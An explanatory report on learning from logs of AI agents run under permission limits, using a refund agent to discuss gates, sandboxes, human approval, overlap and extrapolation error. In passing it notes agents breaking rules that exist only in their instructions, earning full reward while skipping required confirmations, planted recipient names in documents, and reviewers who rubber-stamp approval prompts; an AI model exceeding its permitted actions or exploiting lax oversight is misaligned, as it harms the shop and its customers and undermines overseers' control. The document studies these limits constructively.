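# Learning from the recorded behaviour of AI agents that worked under restricted permissions

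## Agents, logs and the limits under which logs are made

An AI agent is a computer program that carries out a task by repeatedly choosing an action and observing the result. In the agents that companies now deploy, a large language model usually chooses the actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists three components: the model, its written instructions, and its tools, which are functions that look up information or change something, such as querying a database or issuing a refund. The model proposes a tool call, the surrounding software executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of turns.

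Developers record the runs of AI agents and use the records to train later agents. Most of the recorded agents worked under permissions that forbade some actions and required a person's consent for others, so the records contain little or nothing about what happens outside those limits. An agent trained on these records may make mistakes when it is given wider permissions. The problem has no single name, and the relevant work is spread across reinforcement learning (machine learning in which a program learns from numerical scores for its behaviour), causal inference (the part of statistics that studies the effects of actions) and recent engineering of language-model agents.

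This report takes most of its terms from reinforcement learning. The state s is the situation at one step, such as the conversation so far and the order it concerns. The action a is what the agent does in that state, and the reward r is a number that scores the result. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the record of one run, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) represents as a sequence of states and actions from the first step to the last. A log D is a fixed collection of trajectories, and the policy that produced it is the logging policy, π_β.

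*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), for example, tests customer-service agents in a simulated shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders, where a language model plays the customer. The agent cannot see the shop's database directly, but it has seven tools that change the database and eight that do not. A run gets a reward of 1 if the database ends up exactly as correct handling would leave it and the agent has told the customer the necessary facts, and 0 otherwise.

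### Two ways to train on a log

The simpler way is imitation, called behaviour cloning. The developer keeps the successful runs and trains a model to predict the recorded action from the recorded state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that this method assumes an expert produced the data. The developer filters for success to try to get closer to that assumption.

Even with perfect examples, an imitator can accumulate mistakes in long tasks. Suppose it errs with probability ε per step in situations like those in the log. One mistake can lead to a situation that the log does not contain, where ε no longer limits the error rate. Levine and colleagues therefore give a bound on the expected number of mistakes over H steps that grows with H²ε. If a teacher can supply the right action in the situations the imitator reaches, the bound grows only with Hε. For a conversation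 of 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, H²ε is 4 and Hε is 0.2.

Offline reinforcement learning also uses the rewards, including those of failed runs. A common approach estimates Q(s,a), the total reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and then favours the actions with high estimates. This can yield a policy better than any single run in the log. For example, Levine and colleagues suggest that a robot with recordings of one soup made with onions and meat and another made with carrots and cucumbers could probably learn to make one with onions and carrots.

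To do better than the log, the learner has to act differently from it, so it must estimate what would happen if it did, without being able to try anything out. Microsoft Research's *Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds that the learner has no control over the agent that collected the data. If the log lacks the actions that lead to high reward, it may be impossible for any algorithm to find them. Levine and colleagues mention this difficulty, say that nothing can be done about it, and assume for the rest of their tutorial that the log covers the rewarding actions well enough. Permission limits can break that assumption by design, because they stop the agent from taking certain actions.

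### Where the limits sit and what they leave in the log

The trust boundary separates what an agent may do on its own from what is refused, needs approval or is out of its reach. Developers can build it into several parts of the software, and where they put it determines what readers later find in the log.

The most thorough way for a developer to limit a model's use of a tool is never to supply it. The model cannot call the tool, so the trajectory contains no trace of it. Safe reinforcement learning has a similar method called a shield, a program computed from a model of the environment that allows only actions meeting a safety requirement. In one version described in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), the shield removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses. Mathematically, the agent then acts in a smaller environment where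 those actions do not exist. Unless someone stores the list of available actions with the log, a reader cannot tell whether the agent passed over an action or never had it.

A sandbox is a compartment of a computer in which the agent's commands run without access to the rest. *Agentao* (2026) describes a software framework for agents that places a sandbox for shell commands and file access beneath its ordinary permission checks. The log then shows an executed action, followed by an error or by an effect that stayed inside the sandbox, but not what the action would have done outside. A sandbox can also cause log entries to be lost. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for an agent called Cowork, warns that the component that sends out log entries runs inside the agent's virtual machine, and that the network filter silently drops traffic to any address not on the approved list.

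A gate is a program outside the agent that checks each proposed action and allows, refuses or replaces it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users attach a gate to every tool call. The gate can allow, deny or defer the call, ask the user, or rewrite the call's arguments. If several gates disagree, a denial overrides the other decisions. After a denial, the model receives the reason, so the trajectory contains the proposed call followed by a refusal instead of a result. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes a gate that writes an audit record for every denial.

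How much a later learner can infer from a refusal depends on what the log records. Cowork's entry for a permission decision contains the tool's name, the word "accept" or "reject", and the source of the decision (a configuration rule, an attached program or a user), but not the arguments passed to the tool. A log of refunds kept in this format would show that the gate refused a refund but not the amount.

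Some systems hold certain actions until a person reviews them. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation of a widely used toolkit for building agents, lists four options for the reviewer: approve the call, edit it, reject it, or answer in the tool's place. Editing can make the log misleading, because the model's message still contains the call it proposed, while the result comes from the edited call. By default the software adds a note saying what ran, but a developer can turn the note off, and the history then pairs one action with the result of another. Answering in the tool's place can also mislead a model that learns from the log, because the software records the reply as a successful result although no tool ran. Alshiekh and colleagues describe an automatic form of editing, in which a shield placed after the agent replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

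A reviewer selected the approved cases, and it matters how strictly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. In a study that a vendor ran for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt altered to show a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 (13.6%) stopped it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own code, so staff who handle a shop's money may well be more careful. Still, an "approved" entry in a log is weak evidence that anyone examined the action, and it can be even weaker late in a shift.

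An agent can break a limit that exists only in its instructions, and its log may contain the violations. In τ-bench, the software checks payment methods and returns an error if one does not belong to the customer. The airline's baggage allowance, however, appears only in the written rules, and the agent itself enters how many bags the customer must pay for.

### A refund agent

A shop runs a customer-service agent with a refund tool. The agent may refund up to $50 alone. Above $50 and up to $200 it needs a staff member's approval, and it may never refund more than $200. These bands match the three outcomes that *Agentao* assigns to tool calls: allow, prompt and deny. They are also realistic, since OpenAI names "authorizing large refunds" among the actions that call for human oversight. Let the reward be 1 if the case stays closed for thirty days and a later audit finds that the customer was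 owed the sum paid, and 0 otherwise. Four invented rows might look like this:

| Row | State | Proposed action | Decision | Executed action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lamp, $38, arrived chipped | Refund $38 | Gate allows | Refund $38 | 1 |
| 2 | Coat, $120, never arrived | Refund $120 | Staff member approves | Refund $120 | 1 |
| 3 | Chair, $140, one leg scratched | Refund $140 | Staff member edits | Refund $90 | 1 |
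| 4 | Desk, $320, arrived broken | Refund $320 | Gate refuses | None | 0 |

The reward in row 3 is for the $90 refund, and the 0 in row 4 is for the refusal, after which the customer got nothing and reopened the case. A learner that matched rewards to the column of proposed actions would wrongly credit the $140 refund with a success, and would score large refunds as failures although the agent never paid one. If the shop had built its refund tool to accept no amount above $200, row 4 would look different. The agent might have offered $200 or an apology, and the log would not show that the larger refund was missing.

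Let c be the limits in force, and let A_c(s) be the permitted set, meaning the actions the agent can execute in state s under those limits, either alone or after approval. For the shop, A_c(s) contains every refund up to $200, as well as messages and hand-overs to staff. The trust boundary, at $50, divides this set.

The logging policy describes executed actions, so it combines the agent with everything that stood between the agent and the world. If q(ã|s) is the probability that the agent proposes ã, and g_c(a|s,ã) is the probability that the gate and the reviewer turn this proposal into the executed action a, then

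π_β(a|s) = Σ_ã q(ã|s) · g_c(a|s,ã).

Suppose the agent proposes a full refund in 40% of cases like row 2, staff approve 90% of those proposals, and no other proposal is edited to the same amount. The logging policy then pays the full refund with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. In cases like row 4, the approval probability is zero, so the probability of a full refund is also zero however often the agent proposes it. The same holds for every action outside A_c(s). Each entry in the log D contains the state, the proposed action, the executed action, the reward and the next state.

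### Gaps set by rule

Every log is incomplete, and collecting more data usually helps. Epidemiologists also learn from records of past choices, in their case doctors' choices of treatment, and they have worked out when more data doesn't help. *Positivity* (Zivich, Cole and Westreich, 2022) distinguishes gaps that arise by chance from gaps that arise because some people could not have received the treatment at all. In its example, all fifteen people in one group took the action under study. They may come from a population in which people of that kind always take it, or from one in which 1 in 100 does not. In the second population, a sample of fifteen would miss the exceptions 86% of the time, while a sample of a thousand would almost certainly include some. In the first, no sample of any size would contain one. The table of results looks the same either way, so we need outside knowledge to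 tell which population it came from.

A working gate creates a permanent gap in the log. The shop can log ten million conversations without a single refund of $320, so the log fails the condition that statisticians call overlap for any new policy that might pay one. The probability of such a refund is exactly zero only where software enforces the limit. Zivich and colleagues make the same point about penicillin, which doctors should never give to allergic patients but occasionally do by mistake. An agent can likewise break a rule that exists only in its instructions.

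The position of these gaps matters as much as their permanence. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) lists contraindication and illegality among the reasons why a treatment may be absent from medical data, so the data stop where somebody expected harm or the law forbade the treatment. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a tank holds 100 litres, water can flow in at up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. Their shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. A log made under this shield has no record of the valve being opened in the region where the tank might overflow. Because the shield must allow for the worst-case outflow, it also forbids many openings that would have done no damage.

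Other limits exist because nobody has yet checked whether the agent is reliable without them. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-stakes actions "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", a reason that concerns missing evidence and may have little to do with the action itself. The shop could have set its $200 limit after a run of fraud or as a cautious guess in the first week, and the log would be identical. It would be a mistake to extend a trend from small refunds past the limit, because someone may have set the limit where they expected the trend to break. It would be equally unfounded to treat the limit as proof that larger refunds are dangerous.

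### Consequences and permission

Q(s,a) denotes what would happen if the agent acted outside its boundary. This is separate from whether the rules in force allow the action, which depends on whether a is in A_c(s) and, if so, whether it needs approval. If the shop raises its upper limit from $200 to $400, the $320 refund for the broken desk enters the permitted set, but its effect on that customer and on the shop's accounts doesn't change.

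Permission to take an action does not settle whether the action is good. Refunding the desk may be the right outcome even though the agent is not permitted to do it, while a $45 refund to a fraudster is permitted but harmful. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) lists the actions an agent is authorised to perform separately from the safety properties that must hold in every run. Its compliance agent for a financial firm is authorised to file a report on a suspicious transaction but not to approve a loan, however sound the loan. The agent must also never reveal the report to the report's subject, which restricts how it uses an authority it has.

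Permission can also depend on facts that do not change an action's physical effect. *AgentCap* describes a policy that treats two payments differently even though the bank would carry them out in the same way. The policy allows a payment that the user asked for and blocks one whose recipient came from a document the agent had read, since an attacker may have planted the name there.

Rewards do not show whether an action was permitted either. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent in their simulated shop can earn the full reward even if it processes a return without the explicit customer confirmation that the shop's rules require. Training on that reward alone gives a learner no incentive to ask first. Row 4 of the refund log, by contrast, shows that the agent may not pay $320 but not what the payment would have done.

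## What a log with forbidden regions can and cannot show

A developer with a log often wants to know how a different policy would have done in the same situations. The log can provide an estimate if the logging policy π_β had some chance of taking every action that the new policy π might take. This is the overlap condition, which requires π_β(a|s) > 0 wherever π(a|s) > 0.

To evaluate a new policy, a log needs to cover only the actions that policy might take. A shop can therefore use its log to test a policy of smaller refunds even if the log contains no large ones. Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, distinguish this requirement from the stricter one that researchers need when they compare medical treatments, where every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving every treatment.

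### Reweighting the logged results

Where overlap holds, importance weighting gives an estimate of the new policy's average reward. It multiplies each logged reward by the new policy's probability of the recorded action, divided by the logging policy's probability of it:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i [π(a_i|s_i) / π_β(a_i|s_i)] · r_i,

where n is the number of logged decisions. Take the cases like the undelivered coat, in which the shop's logging policy pays the full refund with probability 0.36, and a new policy that would always pay it. A log of 1,000 such cases contains about 360 full refunds. Suppose 342 of them earned a reward of 1. Each gets a weight of 1/0.36, or about 2.78, and the other 640 rows get a weight of zero because the new policy would never do what they record. The estimate is 342 × 2.78 / 1,000 = 0.95, which is the success rate of full refunds.

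The formula is right on average because π_β cancels. An action appears in the log with probability π_β(a|s) and is then weighted by π(a|s)/π_β(a|s), so its expected weight is π(a|s). If π_β(a|s) is zero, the action never appears in the log, and its contribution is missing from the sum. The calculation produces no division-by-zero error, because it only computes weights for actions in the log.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, analysed this failure for "bandits", which are problems with single decisions instead of sequences. They prove that the estimate is off, on average, by exactly the reward that the new policy would have earned from the missing actions. In effect, the formula counts those actions as earning zero, and whether zero is a good or bad result depends on the scale. It is the worst result on the shop's scale, so a policy that pays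 every $320 claim scores 0 and looks useless. If the shop scored good outcomes 0 and bad ones −1, the same policy would get a perfect score from the same log. When Sachdeva and colleagues shifted the rewards in one experiment from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, the policies learned with this formula became much worse.

They also prove that an infinite log would not help. In their example, rewards range from −1 to 0, a good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes unlogged actions 60% of the time and each of them earns −1. The formula omits those actions, which contribute −0.6 to the average, so both policies score −0.1 and a learner could pick either.

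### Two worlds with the same log

The log lacks the information needed to solve the problem, so a better formula would not help. Suppose the shop's first log dates from before the shop had an approval step, when the gate blocked every refund above $50. The log contains 10,000 refunds of up to $50, and audits found that 200 of them (2%) were fraudulent. It also contains blocked requests for larger refunds, which nobody audited. The shop is now considering lifting the limit.

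In world A, 2% of the requests above $50 are fraudulent. In world B, 30% are. Everything else is the same: customers ask for the same sums in the same words, and they react to a refusal in the same way. The probability of any particular log is a product of factors, one set for each decision:

P(log) = Π_i P(s_i) · π_β(a_i|s_i) · P(r_i|s_i, a_i).

Worlds A and B differ only in P(r|s,a) where s is a request above $50 and a is paying it. The logging policy never pays such a request, so that factor never appears in the probability of a log, and every possible log is as likely in world A as in world B. A manager who starts out thinking the two worlds equally likely should still think so after seeing ten million conversations.

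Ordinary sampling error behaves differently. It shrinks with the square root of the number of cases:

| Refunds of up to $50 in the log | 95% range for fraud up to $50 | Possible range for fraud above $50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7% to 2.3% | 0% to 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.97% to 2.03% | 0% to 100% |

If the shop lifted the limit and paid 1,000 larger requests averaging $120, fraud would cost it about $2,400 in world A and $36,000 in world B.

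*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) gives this argument a general form. It calls a possible world consistent with the true one if both would produce the same observed data. It splits the new policy's value into a part from the region of overlap and a part from outside it. The part from the overlap is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. The other part could have any value it takes in a consistent world, and only further assumptions, such as those behind worst-case bounds, can narrow the range.

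Suppose there are 1,000 large requests for every 10,000 small ones, and count each honest refund as 1. For a policy that pays everyone, the identified part of the average value is 9,800/11,000, or 0.891. The unidentified part is 0.089 in world A and 0.064 in world B, so the totals are 0.98 and about 0.95. A fifteenfold difference in fraud among large requests can look small in an average over all requests.

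The argument assumes that the log contains no other trace of the fraud. If the shop investigated a sample of the refused requests, the two worlds would produce different records, and the shop could learn the fraud rate without granting any of them. It would still not learn how customers behave after a large refund.

### What lies behind a forbidden step

Most agents take many steps, and when one step is forbidden, the log also lacks any later situation that the agent can reach only through that step. If the agent had refunded the $320 desk, the customer might have asked whether to send it back, or made a second claim on the same order. The agent is allowed to answer both messages, but the log contains no examples of either because the gate blocked every such refund. The log would include these situations if staff sometimes paid such refunds by phone and the customers then came back to the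 agent.

Researchers measure how far a new policy strays from a log with the concentrability coefficient. Let d_π(s,a) be the probability that policy π reaches state s and takes action a there. Then

C = max over (s,a) of d_π(s,a) / d_πβ(s,a).

In the coat cases, the logging policy pays a full refund with probability 0.36, so a new policy that always does so has a ratio of 1/0.36, or about 2.8. Suppose the new policy also always offers a replacement coat after the refund, which the logging policy did one time in ten. The logging policy takes both steps with probability 0.036, so the ratio rises to about 28. If the gate forbids either step, the ratio is infinite.

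Much of the earlier theory required a limit on this ratio for every possible policy, and any log made under a working gate fails that test. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, require a limit, C, only for the policy the learner is supposed to match. If C is 1, that policy produced the log itself, so imitation is enough. In the simplest case, a repeated choice from one fixed list of actions, they prove that a pessimistic learner, which scores each action by a low estimate of its value, falls short of the best action by at most roughly √(C/N), where N is the number of logged decisions. If C grows tenfold, the developer needs ten times as much data for the same guarantee. For sequences of decisions, the bound also grows with the number of states and the length of the task.

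No amount of data compensates for an infinite C. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm can then guarantee a better result than the logging policy's. This describes the worst case, where the best policy depends on actions outside the log. The guarantees of Rashidinejad and colleagues also apply to target policies other than the best one overall, so the shop may still learn the best policy within its limits if the log covers that policy well.

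*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a developer cannot calculate the best policy's coefficient, C, exactly from the data, because the best policy is unknown. If the gate is written in code, though, the developer can check without statistics whether a new policy may take an action that the gate always refused. If it may, C is infinite for that policy.

Overlap can also exist but be too weak to give a reliable estimate. Importance weighting divides the new policy's probability of each recorded action by the old policy's, then multiplies these ratios across all the steps in a run. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the run gets a weight of about one million, and a few such runs dominate the estimate.

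### Outcomes only for approved cases

Suppose the shop now adds its approval step for refunds between $50 and $200. The log now records what happens when the agent pays such sums, but only for requests that a staff member approved. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this kind of problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their main example, bail, we learn whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases them, and judges do not release people at random. Medicine has an older version, called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Doctors give the definitive test for a disease mainly to patients they already suspect have it, so accuracy figures based on the tested patients can be wrong for everyone else.

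D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made small loans. When the model rejected a loan that the loan officers had made, he could check its decision against the borrower's repayment record. No such record existed for loans that the model would have approved but the officers had refused. A developer who wants to remove an approval step faces this second, harder case, because the new policy would pay requests that staff used to turn down.

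The reviewers may also have known things that the log leaves out. Suppose 1,000 refund requests for about $120 look alike in the log, but reviewers can also see each customer's account history. Of these requests, 800 come from ordinary accounts with a fraud rate of 2%, and 200 come from suspicious accounts with a fraud rate of 60%. That makes 16 and 120 fraudulent requests, for a true rate of 13.6%. Reviewers approve every ordinary request and 10% of the suspicious ones, so the log contains 820 paid refunds, of which 28, or 3.4%, are fraudulent.

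Importance weighting does not correct this if the log omits the account history. Every request then seems to have had the same 82% chance of approval, so every refund gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 3.4%. If the log included the history, each of the 20 suspicious refunds would count ten times, their 12 frauds would count as 120, and the estimate would be exactly right. The shop could fix the problem by logging one more field, provided it knows which field its staff relied on.

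The size of the selection problem also depends on how many requests the reviewers refuse. Anthropic found that users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, which is worrying for supervision but makes the selection problem smaller. If the shop's staff refused only 5% of requests, for example, the true fraud rate could exceed the rate among approved refunds by at most five percentage points. Careful reviewers protect the shop better by refusing more fraudulent requests, but this makes the log more misleading about the fraud rate among all requests.

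#### Using differences between reviewers

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction. It starts with the cases that the most lenient reviewer accepted. The model then rejects more of them, the riskiest first, until it accepts as small a share as a stricter reviewer does. Every remaining case has a known outcome, so the model's failure rate can be compared with the stricter reviewer's, provided the two reviewers saw similar cases. But the method can only test stricter policies, so it cannot evaluate one that accepts cases even the most lenient reviewer refused.

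Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study what can be learned from differences between reviewers. If the shop assigns requests to staff at random, a request that one person refused might have gone to someone who would have approved it. They prove that random assignment alone does not identify the true rate. Among cases that look the same in the log, the reviewer's effect on approval must also be unrelated to the chance of a bad outcome.

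The shop could easily violate that condition. Suppose strict and lenient reviewers disagree about ordinary accounts but treat suspicious ones alike. Comparing reviewers then shows only what happens when more ordinary accounts get refunds, and the estimate is 2% instead of 13.6%. The condition holds if the log includes everything that predicts fraud, or if the unrecorded facts raise or lower every reviewer's chance of approval by the same amount. Otherwise the data support only a range of estimates.

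Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 approved home-loan applications whose repayment outcomes were known. They simulated ten loan officers and hid the outcomes of the applications these officers refused. Weighting by the recorded features did no better than making no correction for the hidden outcomes. The new methods helped more when unrecorded facts had more influence on the officers. The method that used only ranges did better than the exact formula even in the experiment where the formula's condition held, perhaps because ranges are easier to estimate. Because the officers were simulated, the test provides little evidence about how real reviewers differ.

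Some requests never get approval from anyone. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that overlap, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of approval, is rarely a reasonable assumption in this setting, because the cases that people find easiest to refuse never receive an outcome. Even a log with every fact the reviewers saw would not show what would have happened if those requests had been approved.

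More recent work keeps these limits but makes them more precise. D'Amour explains a 2025 result by Ben-Michael and others about a randomised trial in which people decide with or without an AI system's help. The trial identifies the difference in accuracy between the two groups, even though many outcomes are missing. For an AI system that would decide alone, the same data give only a range, which widens with the share of cases that people refused but the system would accept. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, find a similar division for the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They get an exact answer when selection depends only on recorded facts and every kind of case has some definite chance of a recorded outcome, but only a region of possible answers when they allow any kind of selection.

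### Random agents and fixed gates

Overlap depends on executed actions, so a refund that the gate always refuses has a probability of zero however often the agent proposes it. A language-model agent samples its words, so it has at least a small chance of proposing almost anything, and a developer can increase that chance. This randomness cannot provide overlap for such a refund, but it does improve the log inside the permitted set, for example by producing both full and partial refunds for similar damage.

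*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) studies a field experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, on a risk score that advises judges on whether to demand cash bail. The experimenters randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the advice, but the advice itself followed a fixed rule based on points for factors such as age and earlier convictions. In each of the 1,891 cases, the probability of different advice was therefore zero. The experiment can show the effect of giving judges the advice, but importance weighting cannot use it to evaluate a different scoring rule.

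Something has to vary at the point of decision to create overlap. Changing the limits over time can provide that variation. *Off-Policy Evaluation of Bandit Algorithm from Dependent Samples under Batch Update Policy* (2020) considers logs made in batches, where the first batch might allow actions 1, 2 and 3 and the second might allow 1, 2 and 4, so that together they cover all four. A shop that had a $50 limit in March and a $200 limit in April could combine its logs in the same way, as long as April's customers resembled March's. If it raised the limit for the Christmas rush, it would be comparing different customers as well as different limits.

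### Measuring and describing the gaps

A developer can estimate how often a new policy would take actions that had no chance of appearing in the log. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that this probability and the average importance weight add up to 1 in expectation. If the shop's new policy would make refunds above $200 in 8% of conversations, the average weight will settle near 0.92. The check needs only the logged probability of each executed action. For an agent behind a gate, this probability must include the effect of the gate and the reviewer, not just the model's own probability of proposing the action. The check does not show how good the missing actions would be.

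Sachdeva and colleagues compare several ways to handle unlogged actions. The developer can forbid them, which for the shop means keeping the $200 limit. The developer can also fill in the missing rewards, with either the worst possible value or a model's prediction, or cap the probability that the new policy takes unlogged actions. In tests on image classification and credit-card data, forbidding the actions worked poorly, probably because it removed some of the best ones. The cap did well on both datasets. Predictions also did well, but not when the prediction model had fewer input features.

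These results do not carry over directly to permissions. In the experiments, the missing actions had a probability below 1% under a trained policy, whereas a gate can block actions that the agent strongly prefers. A 5% cap on forbidden refunds limits the error in the estimate, but it still allows forbidden refunds and the harm they can do. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) adds new trials to the log, which someone first has to permit.

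It also helps to know where the gaps are. Oberst and colleagues designed an algorithm, OverRule, that describes the region of overlap in short logical rules which a doctor or manager can read. It works in three steps:

1. It finds a compact region that contains most of the recorded cases, for example 95%, and describes it by rules.
2. Within this region, it estimates the probability of each action and marks the cases where every relevant action has more than a small minimum chance.
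3. It fits a second set of rules to the marked cases. The overlap region consists of the cases that satisfy both sets.

The first step is necessary because a statistical model will give a probability for any input, including kinds of cases absent from its training data. For an order of 400 desks, it might give a 50% chance of a refund. To evaluate a new policy, the algorithm counts only the actions that policy might take.

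Oberst and colleagues applied OverRule to prescriptions of antibiotics and of opioids after surgery, and asked medical professionals to judge the opioid rules. On several real datasets, small sets of rules were often about as accurate as models that people cannot read. For the shop, OverRule might output "amount at most $200 and customer account older than a month". The first half would only repeat the gate's code, but the second might reveal an unwritten habit of the reviewers. The algorithm can only use recorded facts, so it would miss a habit based on something the staff saw but the log lacks. Someone would also first have to extract those facts from an agent's conversations into a table of features.

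### Close to a cutoff

A fixed rule still leaves some information near its cutoff. In the shop's first log, the gate paid valid claims of $49 and refused claims of $51. If the customers who made these claims are otherwise alike, the difference in their outcomes shows the effect of paying a claim of about $50. Social scientists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Narita, Okumura and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies*, extend the idea to logging policies with many actions and many features. For each case, they average an action's probability over a small ball around the case's features, then take the limit as the ball shrinks. For a claim of exactly $50, half of the ball lies on the side where the gate pays, so the limit for paying is one half. For a claim of $60, a small enough ball contains only refusals, so the limit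 is zero. Where the limit is above zero, the log identifies the action's average reward, provided that reward does not jump between neighbouring cases.

To evaluate decisions further from the edge, Narita and colleagues assume that the difference in average reward between any two actions is the same for every case. This lets them evaluate any policy, as long as the log links all the actions through shared edges. They applied the method to Mercari, an online marketplace that used a fixed rule to decide who got a coupon, and predicted that giving coupons to more customers would bring in more revenue than it cost. If the assumption is false, their estimate still holds for customers at the edge, which may be enough to evaluate a small shift of the cutoff.

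For the shop, the assumption would mean that paying a claim instead of refusing it is as beneficial at $320 as at $50, which the shop does not know. The comparison at the limit can also fail if customers learn about the limit. Fraudsters would start claiming $49.99, and the customers just below the limit would no longer resemble those just above it. If the developer never gave the agent a refund tool, the comparison can't be made at all because there is no limit.

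Requiring rewards to have no jumps rules out the original world B, where fraud leaps from 2% to 30% as soon as a claim passes $50, but not a world where fraud climbs steadily from 2% at $50 to 30% at $60. The log from below the cutoff would look the same, and the shop could defend a limit of $51 much more easily than one of $60.

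## Overrated actions and the methods that stay close to the log

So far, this report has covered estimating how well a chosen policy would do. Offline reinforcement learning uses such estimates to choose the policy, so an error about an unlogged action can change what the agent does. A learner that maximises estimated value tends to pick the actions it overrates most. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the underlying mistake extrapolation error, which is when the learner gives unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that its data do not contain.

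### How one wrong value spreads

Q-learning, a standard way to estimate Q(s,a), starts from arbitrary values and corrects them one logged step at a time. If the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and reached state s′, the update is

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max_a′ Q(s′,a′)].

Here α sets the size of each correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The square bracket adds the reward to the value of the next action with the highest estimate. The maximum covers every action, including those that never appear in the log for that state.

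Updates change only the values of logged actions, so the value of an unlogged action is never corrected. For values stored in a table, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the learner treats an unlogged action as if it ended the run with a reward equal to its starting value. An unlogged $320 refund would therefore keep whatever value the programmer first gave it. A neural network instead estimates the value from similar actions, and the estimate can be arbitrarily wrong.

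Suppose a customer reports that a $320 desk arrived broken. The agent can hand the case to staff at once or ask for a photo. After the photo arrives, it looks up the order. It can then hand the case over, offer $200 or refund the full $320. The gate has always blocked the full refund. Let α and γ both be 1, and let the reward come only at the end. Suppose the full refund would earn 0.2 on average, because most such claims are fraudulent, but a neural network estimates 0.9.

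| Step | Action | In the log? | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hand over at once | Yes | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | Ask for a photo | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Look up the order | Yes | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 3 | Hand over | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Offer $200 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Refund $320 | No | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The update for step 2 takes the maximum of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, so looking up the order gets a value of 0.9. The next update copies this value to step 1. The learner now ranks asking for a photo above handing over at once, which is wrong even though the log covers both actions well. Keeping the gate in place would stop the refund at step 3, but by then the agent would have passed up its best option.

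Some estimates are too low and others too high, but picking the action with the highest estimate tends to select one that is too high. If ten unlogged actions are each worth 0.5 and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the highest estimate will average about 0.81. An agent that learns by acting would try the overrated action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an agent that learns from a fixed log cannot try the action.

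The experiment that first isolated the effect used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. Fujimoto and colleagues had one agent act in the simulator while a second agent, running the same algorithm, learned only from recordings. They tried three logs:

- a million steps from an agent in training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety
- the recordings that the acting agent was itself learning from, shared with the second agent as they came in
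- a million steps from a fully trained expert.

The second agent did much worse than the acting agent every time, and its value estimates were unstable or grew out of control. The shared recordings are the most informative case because both agents learned from the same data, but only one chose the actions. With the expert's log, the learner soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that it overrated. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar failure in Atari video games, where existing algorithms did worse than the policy that produced the log. These experiments had no permission limits, so extrapolation error can be severe even without them.

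### Restricting actions or lowering their values

The most direct remedy is to take the maximum only over actions that the log contains in that state:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s,a) + α · [r + γ · max_{a′: (s′,a′) ∈ D} Q(s′,a′)].

In the desk example, the maximum at step 3 falls to 0.5, so asking for a photo is also worth 0.5 and the agent correctly hands the case over at once. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, if the same action in the same state always has the same result and the log consists of whole trajectories, this rule finds the best policy that uses only logged steps. From any logged state, that policy does at least as well as the one that produced the log.

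Customer conversations are rarely identical, so an agent will often meet a state that the log does not contain. For large problems, Fujimoto and colleagues therefore train a generative model to suggest actions similar to the logged ones. A second network adjusts each suggestion slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method is close to imitation when it uses one suggestion and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning as suggestions and adjustments become unlimited. It was the only method in their tests that matched or beat the logging policy on every task.

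However, similarity is unreliable near a permission limit. If the log contains many refunds of $195, the method may treat a refund of $205 as similar, although the gate never allowed one. A developer who knows the limit should enforce it separately.

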